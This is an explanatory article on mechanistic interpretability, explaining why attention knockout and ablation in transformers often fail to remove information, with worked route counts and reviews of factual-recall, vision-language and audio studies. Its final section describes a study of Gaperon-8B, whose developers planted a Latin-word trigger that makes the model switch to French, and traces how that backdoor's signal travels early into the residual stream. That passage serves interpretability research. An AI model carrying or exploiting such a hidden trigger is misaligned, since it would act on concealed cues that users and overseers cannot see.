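# Why blocking one information pathway in a transformer rarely removes the information from its outputs

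## How a transformer carries information, and what it means to block a route

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour, often disable one part of a transformer and see what changes, as geneticists do with genes. The output often hardly changes, even when the disabled part carried information relevant to it. Much of the reason is how the network's parts are connected.

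### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, its embedding, and each layer adds to it:

x(l) = x(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here x(l) is the vector after layer l, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts, an attention layer and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

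Each layer adds its output to the sum without overwriting what came before, so whatever layer 3 added is still there at layer 30 unless some later component adds its negative (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this). Any component can therefore influence any later one, however many layers lie between them.

An MLP reads and writes at a single position, and only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads. Each head scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads at those positions to the current position's stream. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) based experiments on the fact that attention is the only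 route between positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple", anything about "Beats Music" that influences the prediction at "by" must have crossed at least one attention connection.

### Routes and cuts

A route is a chain of attention and residual connections by which information can get from one place in the network to another. Information from the source token, "Music", can move directly to "by" in any layer, or it can move to "owned" in an early layer and from there to "by" in a later one. In the second case, "owned" is a relay token, because later positions can get the source's information from it instead of from the source. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the collection of indirect paths between two tokens their runway. They point out that the receiving token controls only its direct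 connection to the source. It can give a relay more or less weight, but it cannot separate the source's information from everything else the relay holds.

GPT-J, one of the models Geva and colleagues studied, has 28 layers. If each word is one token, "Music" is three positions before "by", and at each layer its information can stay where it is or move to a later position. There are 4,060 possible routes from "Music" to "by", one for each way of spreading three steps over 28 layers. Only 28 of them are single jumps, one per layer, so blocking that direct connection in every layer still leaves 4,032 routes open. For tokens twenty positions apart, the total is nearly ten trillion. Most of these routes surely carry nothing of interest. The count includes every route the architecture permits, and only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

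This view of networks predates its use on language models. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie studied image classifiers with the same additive connections. Since the signal can pass through each block or skip it, n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. Most single deletions made no noticeable difference in their 54-block network. In a conventional network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance.

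A cut is a set of connections that includes at least one from every route between a source and the output. Blocking connections is certain to remove an input token's information from the output only if the blocked connections form a cut. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, proved a general result of this kind, mainly with brains rather than transformers in mind. If a system's output depends on a message, then an unbroken chain of connections, each carrying information about the message, leads from the input to the output. If the connections in a cut carry no information about the message, the output is independent of it. They also warn against thinking of information as a fluid, because a node can send the same content down several connections at once, so no conservation law holds. Blocking nine of ten connections that carry the same content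 may therefore remove none of it from the output.

A simple cut for a single source token is to prevent every later position from attending to it in every layer. Blocking only the last position is not enough, because it can still get the token's information from positions in between. Blocking all later positions from layer 10 onwards is not enough either, because they may have already copied the information in the first nine layers.

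Even a complete cut is guaranteed to block only information that has no other way in, and a message may be available at several inputs from the start. The model can also supply information from facts stored in its weights. The word "Apple" appears nowhere in "Beats Music is owned by", but the model's parameters can supply it at many depths. According to Elhage and colleagues, the embedding and the final matrix can by themselves encode that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", without any layer in between. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add facts about a subject at the subject's own position, and that some attention heads in the upper layers have parameters linking subjects to their attributes. Cutting off the subject token removes the input they all depend on, whereas disabling one of the places that store the fact leaves the others working.

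### Three kinds of intervention

Attention knockout blocks the connection between two chosen positions by setting their attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of how irrelevant images distract models that process pictures and text, describes the parameters and all other attention connections as unchanged. But the remaining weights must still sum to one, so the attention taken from the blocked token goes to the others. Because a softmax over finite scores never gives exactly zero, a knockout also puts the model in a state it does not reach by itself.

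Experimenters commonly block a window of neighbouring layers. Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, explains that blocking a single layer is not enough because information can bypass it through the residual connections. The information stays in the residual stream and can cross at the next layer. A window makes this harder, but information can still cross at the open layers before and after it.

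Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as a neuron, a head or a whole layer, with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer replacement values from a well-chosen second prompt. Swapping activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark but keeps the information that the text is English and concerns a location. Zero ablation removes all of this information, and zero has no special meaning for an activation.

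The choice of replacement value greatly affects the results. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. It deletes the component's contribution, and it may also "spoof" later components by giving them a value that indicates a different input or fits no input. To isolate the damage from deletion, they searched for the constant that hurts the model least, and tested it on GPT-2 small in a task where the model must pick the right one of two names. For the median component, the harm from this best constant was 33% of the harm from mean ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 11% of that from zeros. The best constant already removes all of the component's information about the input, so the extra harm from the other methods is all due to spoofing. A big drop in performance after zero ablation is therefore poor evidence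 of how much information a component carried. Researchers still use zero ablation, however. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, relied on it to test sets of components that supposedly carry out particular tasks, and checked that their conclusions held under mean ablation.

Projecting out a direction is even more selective. Suppose a unit vector v in activation space represents a concept. Replacing an activation x with x − (v·x)v removes the component of x along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Anything downstream that reads only along v then receives zero. But the projection does not remove copies of the concept encoded in other directions or at other positions, and a later layer can write along v again.

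### Direct effect and total effect

Researchers often measure an intervention's effect with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common measures because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so each component's contribution can be added up. Contributions to a probability don't add up this way, because the same two-logit increase may raise it by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference can still mislead, because it also rises when the wrong token's score falls and the correct token's score stays the same.

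*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of altering a component. The direct effect is the change in the output when everything else keeps its original value, and the total effect is the change when everything after the component is allowed to react. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference. If we delete the head and hold the rest of the network fixed, the difference falls by 3, so the direct effect has size 3. If the rest of the network can react, a later layer might add 2 more than before. The difference would then fall by only 1, so the total effect would have size 1. Only components at the output position can have a direct effect, because information from other positions must pass through attention to get there.

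We would expect a component's total effect to be larger than its direct effect, because removing it should also disrupt the components that depend on it. When the total effect is smaller, something downstream has compensated for the removal. Older work can use these terms differently. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), the direct effect is the part of an input change's effect that reaches the output *without* passing through the component under study.

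### Present, used, recoverable

Papers on these experiments make three claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the information is present in the activations. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. A probe's failure on one component is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be spread across several components. Venkatesh and colleagues give an example in which one connection carries a bit that has been randomly flipped or left unchanged, and another carries a record of whether it was flipped. Neither connection alone provides any information about the original bit, but together they determine it.

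Whether the output uses the information is a separate question, and answering it requires intervening on the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how the field learned this. Researchers first read attention patterns as explanations of a model's predictions, then found that very different patterns could give the same prediction. A probe can also read information from the activations even when that information has no effect on the model's output.

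Finally, a little further training can restore an answer that the model no longer gives. This concerns what remains in the weights, so a model may pass every test of whether it uses the information and still fail this one. The training data must not contain the answer, because otherwise the model may just be learning it again.

### When either of two inputs is enough

A simple function shows how blocking one route can fail to remove information. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1, which gives 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Removing either input alone therefore has no effect, even though together they account for the whole output. If a and b are routes, both must be cut to remove the information.

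The example also shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose a and b are copies of a single input bit, which is 1 half the time. Mean ablation replaces both with 0.5, so the output is min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. An experimenter who looks only at inputs where the bit is 1 will still see the right answer, even though the output no longer depends on the bit. Inputs where the bit is 0 show the problem, because the output is 1 there too.

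In a real transformer, an output can survive an intervention in three ways. The simplest is through parallel copies, as with a and b, where several components or positions already held the information and the intervention missed some of them.

Later components also respond when a route is blocked. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy example in which a second component writes nothing while the first has its normal value, but writes the missing amount once the first is removed. Observing only the intact network would not reveal this backup. A later component can also respond by doing less. Suppose a head writes 3 and a later unit regularly writes −2 in response, for a net contribution of 1. Removing the head may leave the unit with nothing to offset, so the output falls by 1 instead of 3, even though no other part has taken over the head's work.

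The remaining possibility is that the model recomputes the information from other context. Suppose an experimenter takes the sentence "Marie said that she was tired" and removes every sign that the name is a woman's from the activations at "Marie". A later layer can still get that information from "she" and write it back into the stream. Even blocking every route from "Marie" to the output would therefore not remove the information from the output.

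## Blocking the path from a subject to its fact

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find the layers where the last position of a factual prompt receives the information needed for the answer. They took prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and for each model kept only the prompts it completed correctly. This left 1,209 prompts for a GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a subject, such as "Beats Music", and words that express a relation, such as "is owned by". They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject tokens or the other tokens, in a window of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. They then moved the window up through the network and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed.

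### What the knockouts removed

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject afterwards. This order was the same whether the subject came before or after the relation in the prompt, so it does not simply follow word order.

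Information about the subject probably arrives late because facts take many layers to build up at the subject's own position. Even at the moment of transfer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the tokens that the subject's vector pointed to, and attention then moved it to first place. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's vector with an earlier version of it in the input to GPT-2's attention layers, the share of prompts in which any attention layer put the answer first fell by up to 50%. This may be why blocking a nine-layer window does so much damage even though the other 39 layers stay open, because layers that read the subject too early pick up little of the fact.

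In GPT-2, blocking the last position from attending to every subject token except the final one usually left the prediction intact. When the only subject token left open was an earlier one, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. The final subject token has already attended to the earlier ones, so for the subject "Beats Music", blocking "Beats" while leaving "Music" open removes very little information.

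After a 60% fall, an answer that started with a probability of 0.5 would still have 0.2, which could easily keep it the model's first choice in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Geva and colleagues also looked at each attention layer's output at the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's output had the right answer as its top token. Blocking the subject reduced this share to 30.2%. In GPT-J, the share fell from 76.7% to 27.8%. MLPs at the last position put the answer first in 31.3% of GPT-2 prompts, and in about a tenth of those prompts no attention layer had done so. The links between subjects and answers in GPT-2's attention parameters were spread over 150 heads.

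### How wide a window should be

Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The order of relation and subject stayed the same, and wider windows did more damage. However, blocking the relation tokens in any single layer of GPT-2 made no significant difference, so an experimenter who tried only single layers could have concluded that GPT-2 does not need to read the relation. Geva and colleagues suggest that the information moves between tokens in several layers.

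Blocking a wider window of layers may make a model fail for reasons unrelated to any particular fact. A window of twenty-one layers, for example, prevents GPT-J from reading most of its prompt for three quarters of its depth. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in small models. A nine-layer window covered 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models and impaired them much more than the large ones. With narrower windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

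Blocking even a wide window of layers leaves the others open, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may have leaked between two positions before the blocked layers. They argue that a connection must be important if blocking it does damage despite the leakage. This supports their positive findings, but a small drop doesn't show that a connection is unimportant, because leakage would produce a small drop too. Relay tokens could also still read the subject.

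Results from a single layer can be misleading. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from four families using causal tracing, which corrupts the input and restores single activations, on 100 facts per model. The researchers restored the vector at the final subject token, then kept either the attention output or the MLP output of one influential layer corrupted. Keeping the MLP output corrupted removed 70% to 89% of the recovery in their four main models. Keeping the attention output corrupted removed 31% in GPT-2 XL, 11% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, 8% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and nothing in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Yet restoring early attention in the Qwen and DeepSeek models had made it look important. The researchers explain this mismatch by suggesting that information blocked at one attention layer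 can pass through another.

When Choe and colleagues instead zeroed the attention output at that position in five consecutive early layers, the share of top-ranked tokens related to the subject fell substantially in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The comparison between the two tests is only suggestive, because they differ in replacement values and outcome measures as well as in the number of layers blocked. Results also varied within model families. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention as the Qwen models did, and a larger DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

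Windows can mislead in the other direction too, by making many small effects look like one important site. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time produced a second peak of influence in layers 18 to 25, but no MLP in that region recovered more than about 3% of the lost probability when tested alone. They concluded that the peak was a sum of many small, redundant contributions. Their experiment restored activations and did not block attention, but small effects add up across a window in the same way. A peak in a windowed plot shows that the layers matter jointly, and narrower tests are needed to find out whether one of them accounts for most of the effect.

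### Where the blocked attention goes

A knockout hands the blocked attention to the remaining tokens. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derived the exact change while developing a way to show which parts of an image led a model to a given word. Let B be the total weight that a head gave to the blocked tokens. Removing their terms from the softmax's denominator makes every remaining weight grow by the same factor:

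new weight = old weight / (1 − B)

If a head gave 60% of its attention to the subject, blocking the subject multiplies all its other weights by 2.5. The result mixes two effects, which Wahba and colleagues separate with a first-order approximation. Let A be a token's original weight and G the rate at which the answer's score rises as the head gives that token more weight. Then

fall in score ≈ Σ A·G over blocked tokens − [B / (1 − B)] × Σ A·G over remaining tokens

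The first sum is the loss from the removed attention, and the other term is what the redistributed attention adds. Suppose the subject has weight 0.6 and G = 5, while the remaining tokens share 0.4 and have G = 2. Removing the subject subtracts 3 points and the redistribution adds back 1.2, so the score falls by 1.8. If the remaining tokens had G = −2, the same knockout would lower the score by 4.2, even though the subject's contribution would still be 3. On six models that process images and text, this approximation ranked heads almost exactly as real knockouts did, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999. Both were measured at the head's own layer, before any changes in later layers.

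The redistribution matters most for tokens that take up a lot of attention without contributing much content. In GPT-style models, the first token often does this, whatever word it is. If a head gives it 90% of its attention, blocking it multiplies all the other weights by ten. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position did substantial damage regardless of the word there. When they repeated their experiment with that position left open, the largest fall in probability from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, the fall from blocking the non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Some of the difference may reflect a real loss of information about the subject, since the first token often belongs to it. But missing facts about the subject cannot explain all of the 60% fall.

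Mamba models are a useful comparison because they have no softmax attention. Each layer carries a state from token to token, letting part of it decay and adding input from the new token. The result can still be written as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so an experimenter can set one token's weight to zero. The weights need not sum to one, so zeroing one leaves the others unchanged. Endy and colleagues did this in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, and ran ordinary knockouts in GPT-2, using 672 facts that all the models knew.

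Blocking the subject in the later-middle layers hurt performance in all of the models. The pattern that Geva and colleagues found therefore also appears where no attention is redistributed, so redistribution cannot fully explain it. The first token had a strong effect in GPT-2 but none in the Mamba models. GPT-2 also depended on reading the relation in very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on reading it in late ones. In the Mamba models, Endy and colleagues could also block only part of the state. Blocking the slowest-decaying third did nearly as much damage as blocking all of it, whereas blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect.

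In one experiment, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result has no explanation yet. The connection may have been lowering the answer's probability, or the knockout may have put the model in a state where its probabilities mean little.

### Mechanisms that add up

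The answer's remaining probability after a knockout need not come from leaked information about the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each component directly added to the score of each possible answer, and split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it had read. They found four kinds of contribution:

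- Subject heads read the subject and promote things associated with it, whatever the question. One such head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read the relation and promote many possible answers of the right type, such as Italy, Spain and other countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read both and promote the correct answer more than the alternatives.
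- MLPs at the last position promote many answers of the right type, much as relation heads do.

Chughtai and colleagues call recall of this kind additive and set three conditions for it. Several components must each contribute positively to the correct answer. They must affect the full list of possible answers in qualitatively different ways. And they must reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if none of them alone gives it the highest score. In their toy example, a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 end up above zero, and if either circuit is removed, no number does.

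Removing only one of two spare copies, like the inputs of min(1, a + b), doesn't change the output. The definition of additivity excludes identical copies by requiring components to differ in kind. Removing an additive component, by contrast, lowers the answer's score by whatever that component contributed, and the losses from several removals add up as long as nothing later in the network reacts. The model may still give the correct answer after a single removal if that answer's lead was large enough, so counting only correct answers doesn't show whether the removal reduced the lead or a spare copy preserved it.

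The result also depends on which wrong answer the experimenter compares with the right one. Suppose a subject head adds 4 each to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 3 each to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". Italy wins with 7, ahead of Rome with 4 and Spain with 3. Removing the relation head leaves Italy and Rome tied at 4, so the model can no longer pick out the right answer. But the logit difference between Italy and Spain is 4 both before and after the removal, so an experimenter who used that measure would conclude that the relation head did nothing. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work on how GPT-2 chooses between two names, because comparing one name with another hides whatever makes the model favor names over other words.

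Their account offers another explanation for the knockout results. With the Colosseum blocked, relation heads and MLPs would still raise the score of every country, including Italy, so the answer would keep some of its probability even though nothing about the Colosseum had reached the last position. Leakage probably contributes too. The mixed heads often drew the correct answer from the relation tokens as well as from the subject, which Chughtai and colleagues attribute to subject information that had moved to the relation tokens earlier. Blocking only the subject would not block that information.

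Most of their evidence is about direct effects in the intact model, and they used a small set of handwritten prompts. However, they also patched other activations into the strongest relation heads, and on average this did not reduce performance. This fits the view that the output of these heads barely depends on the subject. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, although the relation heads of larger models seemed to depend somewhat more on the subject.

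### When either of two sources is enough

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies a case in which a model has two sources of information for the same decision. The model, Laya, has 28 layers and 421 million parameters, and it chooses among given options in one pass without writing text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, preceded by a marker token where Laya computes the option's score. To separate the two sources, the experimenters moved each name onto another option's description and counted how often Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description.

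A fine-tuned version of Laya made this mistake on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced the rate to 16.2%, a fall of 50.7 points, and blocking it in all 28 layers still left a rate of 3.8%. No single layer matched the effect of blocking those four. Blocking layer 16, the most influential, lowered the rate by 41.2 points, and several other layers each lowered it by at least five when blocked alone. Ablating a single head never lowered the rate by more than 8.8 points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. A head's attention to the names did not correlate with the effect of removing that head, so the attention weights would not have helped to identify the influential heads.

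With names and descriptions in their proper places, the intact model answered 90.3% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 90.6% when the markers could not read the names in any layer and 88.4% when they could not read the descriptions, so blocking either source alone had little effect. Khan and colleagues also tested the model on a larger set of 951 questions with all descriptions deleted, leaving only the names. Accuracy was then 83.8%, and it fell to 12.7%, no better than guessing, when the names were also blocked in all layers.

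With the descriptions deleted and the names blocked only in layers 14 to 17, the model still answered 61.5% correctly. Blocking the same layers had removed most of the mistakes in the conflict test because it weakened the signal from the names enough for the descriptions to outweigh it. With the descriptions gone, the information from the names that got through in the other 24 layers was usually enough to produce the correct answer.

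Khan and colleagues also tried to repair the model's internal state after a name swap by copying marker vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped ones. Copying before layer 13 recovered less than 5% of the correct option's lead, because the markers read the swapped names again in the following layers. Copying after layer 16 recovered 90% on the questions used to select components and 70% on the others.

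These results come from one architecture and synthetic questions, and Khan and colleagues had expected the reading to happen in the first third of the network. They also repeated the knockouts on another version of Laya, whose training had included options with shuffled or meaningless names. This version followed the misplaced name on only 11.2% of the questions. The rate rose to 55.9% when they blocked the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, and to 68.8% when they blocked them in all layers. The model still read the names in the same layers as the first version did, but the descriptions outweighed them.

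## Blocking the path from a question to its answer

Geva and colleagues blocked attention in a window of layers, so information about the subject could still cross in the layers they left open. Blocking a connection in every layer prevents this, but information can still travel through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that blocked a connection in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. The model turns each image into tokens, about 2,300 on average in the paper's prompts, and processes them in the same sequence as the words of the question.

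The aim was to explain why the model does worse when the question comes before the image. On NaturalBench, a benchmark that combines two images with two questions in each group, the model answered 79.2% of the image-question pairs correctly when the question came last and 75.3% when it came first.

### Blocking the answer position in all 36 layers

For the knockout, Abhinandan and colleagues used 250 yes/no pairs, each with an image and a question. They stopped the last position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the question in any layer. They then did the same with the image, and with a random stretch of text as long as the question. The table shows how accuracy changed.

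| Blocked from the answer position | Question first (accuracy 0.576) | Question last (accuracy 0.588) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

Only the drops of 0.056 and 0.096 differ clearly from zero. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model computes its answer from the question when the question comes last, and from the image when the question comes first.

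The results also fit another explanation. In both orders, the damage came from blocking whichever was nearer the answer, the image or the question. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so when the question comes last, its tokens can attend to the image and carry information from it to the answer. This would explain how a model can do no worse on questions about an image when the answer's direct attention to the image is blocked. When the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it. Abhinandan and colleagues showed that they do by asking two different questions about one picture and comparing the image tokens' vectors. The vectors were identical when the image came first, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, but the similarity fell to 0.825 by the final layer when the question came first.

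Blocking the image in the question-first order therefore also blocks any information about the question that the image tokens have gathered. NaturalBench is built so that a model that ignored the question would get only about half of the pairs right. This model got 75.3%, so it must be getting the question somehow.

### Counting the remaining routes

Abhinandan and colleagues point out that their knockout leaves indirect routes open. When the question comes last, the relay tokens are the punctuation after it and the instruction to answer yes or no. These tokens can still attend to the question, and the answer position can still attend to them.

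Take one question token and one relay token. The relay token can read the question token in any layer i, and the answer position can read the relay token in any later layer j. Layer j has to be later because what the relay token picks up in layer i enters its residual stream only at the end of that layer. The number of ways to choose the two layers is

36 × 35 / 2 = 630

The knockout therefore removes 36 direct routes from each question token and leaves 630 two-step routes through each relay token. With ten relay tokens, there are 6,300 two-step routes and 321,300 three-step routes that pass through two relays. When the question comes first, every image token can also act as a relay, and 2,305 of them add about 1.45 million two-step routes.

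These routes are possible, but the model may not use them. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of which routes the same model uses. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They worked out what each component carried by copying activations between runs with different images and questions.

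The model first identifies the relevant panel at the word "star", well before the answer position. Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 do most of this. Another sixteen heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, then bring the panel's location to the answer position, where the model uses it to read the letter from the image. If the two groups of heads were confined to exactly those layers, they could use only 29 of the 630 pairs of layers.

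When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the second group of heads from reading the text at the answer position, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases. Blocking sixteen random heads from the same layers left the answer unchanged in 99.8%. Nearly all permitted routes were still open, but they did not carry the location. The task is artificial, and ordinary questions may use more routes.

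### Whether the fall was partial

Abhinandan and colleagues use the indirect routes to explain why accuracy fell only partway when they blocked the path from the question to its answer. But the model had little accuracy to lose, since it started at 0.588, only 0.088 above random guessing.

The model answered 147 of the 250 pairs correctly before the knockout and 133 afterwards. Guessing would give about 125, with a standard deviation of about 8. The knockout removed 14 of the 22 correct answers above the guessing level, and the remaining 8 could easily be luck. The result is compatible with a complete loss of the information from the question, so it is weak evidence that relay tokens carried any. If the model had scored 79.2% on a sample this size, as it did on the full benchmark, it would have had 73 correct answers above the guessing level, and a partial loss would have been much easier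 to recognize.

In the question-first order, blocking the image left accuracy at 0.480, no better than guessing. When Abhinandan and colleagues extended the block from the last position to every position after the question, cutting off the image lowered accuracy by 0.204, to 0.372. A model that has only lost information should score about half on a balanced sample, so the wider block probably had another effect too, such as pushing the model towards one of the two answers. They treat this version only as supporting evidence because its results were less clean.

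### Better evidence for relay tokens

A more convincing test compares blocking the direct connection with blocking the relay. *Back to the Question* does this for information that harms the answer. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model of the same family, answered 2,323 questions correctly with only the relevant image present but failed on them when the prompt also contained five irrelevant images. The experimenters then blocked attention to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17:

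- Blocking it from the answer position repaired 3% of the failures.
- Blocking it from all text tokens repaired 47%.
- Blocking it from every token repaired 56%.

The direct connection therefore mattered very little, and most of the repairable interference went through the text. This test is easier to interpret than the one on Qwen3-VL because it used only questions that the model could answer until irrelevant images were added. Some interference may also have passed from one image to another before reaching the text, and blocking only the text tokens would not prevent that.

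Being close to the answer is not enough to make a token a relay. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, and an instruction to use one of them. Blocking attention from the generated tokens to the image or text, in windows of three layers, had little effect. Blocking attention from the instruction tokens to the image or text did much more damage. The important words in the instruction were those that named the source to use. Blocking the words about the answer's format, which were also near the end of the prompt, made little difference.

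Whether a model reads its source directly also depends on the task. *Direct or Mediated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared transcribing speech with answering questions about recordings in four models that process sound, blocking connections in windows of five layers. For transcription, stopping the answer tokens from reading the audio generally did the most damage. For questions, stopping the prompt tokens from reading the audio, or the answer tokens from reading the prompt, did more damage. The audio-to-prompt connections tended to matter in earlier layers and the prompt-to-answer connections in later ones, the order a two-step route requires.

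The difference probably arises because a transcript must contain every word in order, which is a lot for a few prompt tokens to hold, whereas answering a question usually requires one fact. In one of the models, Step-Audio-R1, however, transcription also depended strongly on the connection from the prompt to the answer.

Information can also reach a relay token without the model using it in its answer. When the same experimenters joined two clips into one recording, three of the four models answered only 35% to 67% of questions about the clips correctly, although each model had recognized at least 85% of the clips when given them one at a time. Linear probes trained on those three models' prompt tokens, which served as the relay tokens, could still identify the sounds with 67% to 90% accuracy at the best layers.

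### When the answer needs both the source and the context

The reverse experiment leaves the direct connection open and blocks the relay tokens. If relay tokens held only spare copies, blocking them should do no harm. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, using Qwen3-8B, a text model with 36 layers. They put 100 names into five short prompts, one of which states that a person is "my friend" and then asks for the friend's name. The model only had to copy the name.

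They stopped the other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name, but the answer position could still attend to both the name and those tokens. Unlike in an ordinary knockout, the lost attention did not shift to other tokens, because they set the blocked weights to zero after the softmax.

Exact copying often failed. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the right person, such as "George" for Orwell. Two of the five prompts also produced many wrong answers. For example, when asked which of an apple, a mouse, Nobel and a flute was a person's name, the model answered "Mouse".

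In those two prompts, the answer position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its original values, almost all the answers named the right person again. The surrounding tokens had therefore been helping the answer position find the name. Letting those tokens read the name in just layers 5 and 6 greatly improved exact copying in both prompts.

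He and colleagues then blocked the answer position from reading the name and let the surrounding tokens read it. The name could still reach the answer position in two steps, through any of those tokens, yet almost all of the answers were wrong. The name itself is evidently stored mostly at its own position, while the surrounding tokens hold information about where to look and what to do with the name. The test shows only that these tokens do not hold enough to produce the name by themselves, so they might still hold some fragment of it that helps the model choose "Orwell" over "George".

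The earlier function, min(1, a + b), describes two routes that can replace each other. Copying a name needs both inputs, so it is closer to min(a, b), which falls to zero when either input does. Blocking the surrounding tokens can therefore have a large effect even if the name does not travel through them.

In one exception, He and colleagues added a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". The model then recovered more names without reading them directly, though most of its answers were still wrong. The description alone could not identify Einstein, since Newton was also a physicist, so its tokens must have stored something about the name. Adding a wrong profession did not help, and adding "a human" barely helped.

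### Blocking too late

A knockout can also fail because the information has already arrived. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a trigger in its training data. When three particular Latin words (nine tokens) follow an English text, the model continues in French. The paper measures the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

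They then blanked out what attention can read at the trigger tokens, in growing ranges of layers. When the range began at the first layer, the model stayed with English, no matter how many layers they added. When they blanked only late layers, the model still switched to French. As they extended this range to earlier layers, the French signal weakened gradually until the range reached layer 17.

This happens because the trigger's information moves early. Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather it into the last position, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. From then on, most of it stays in that position's residual stream, where blocking attention cannot remove it. By layer 28, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens made almost no difference.

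Blanking the first layer alone was enough, even though later layers could still attend to the trigger tokens. This is probably because blanking it stopped the tokens from combining into words. The trigger still worked when Kulumba and colleagues rearranged its words in most orders, but usually failed when they scrambled the tokens within and between words. Blanking the first layer may also have done more general damage.

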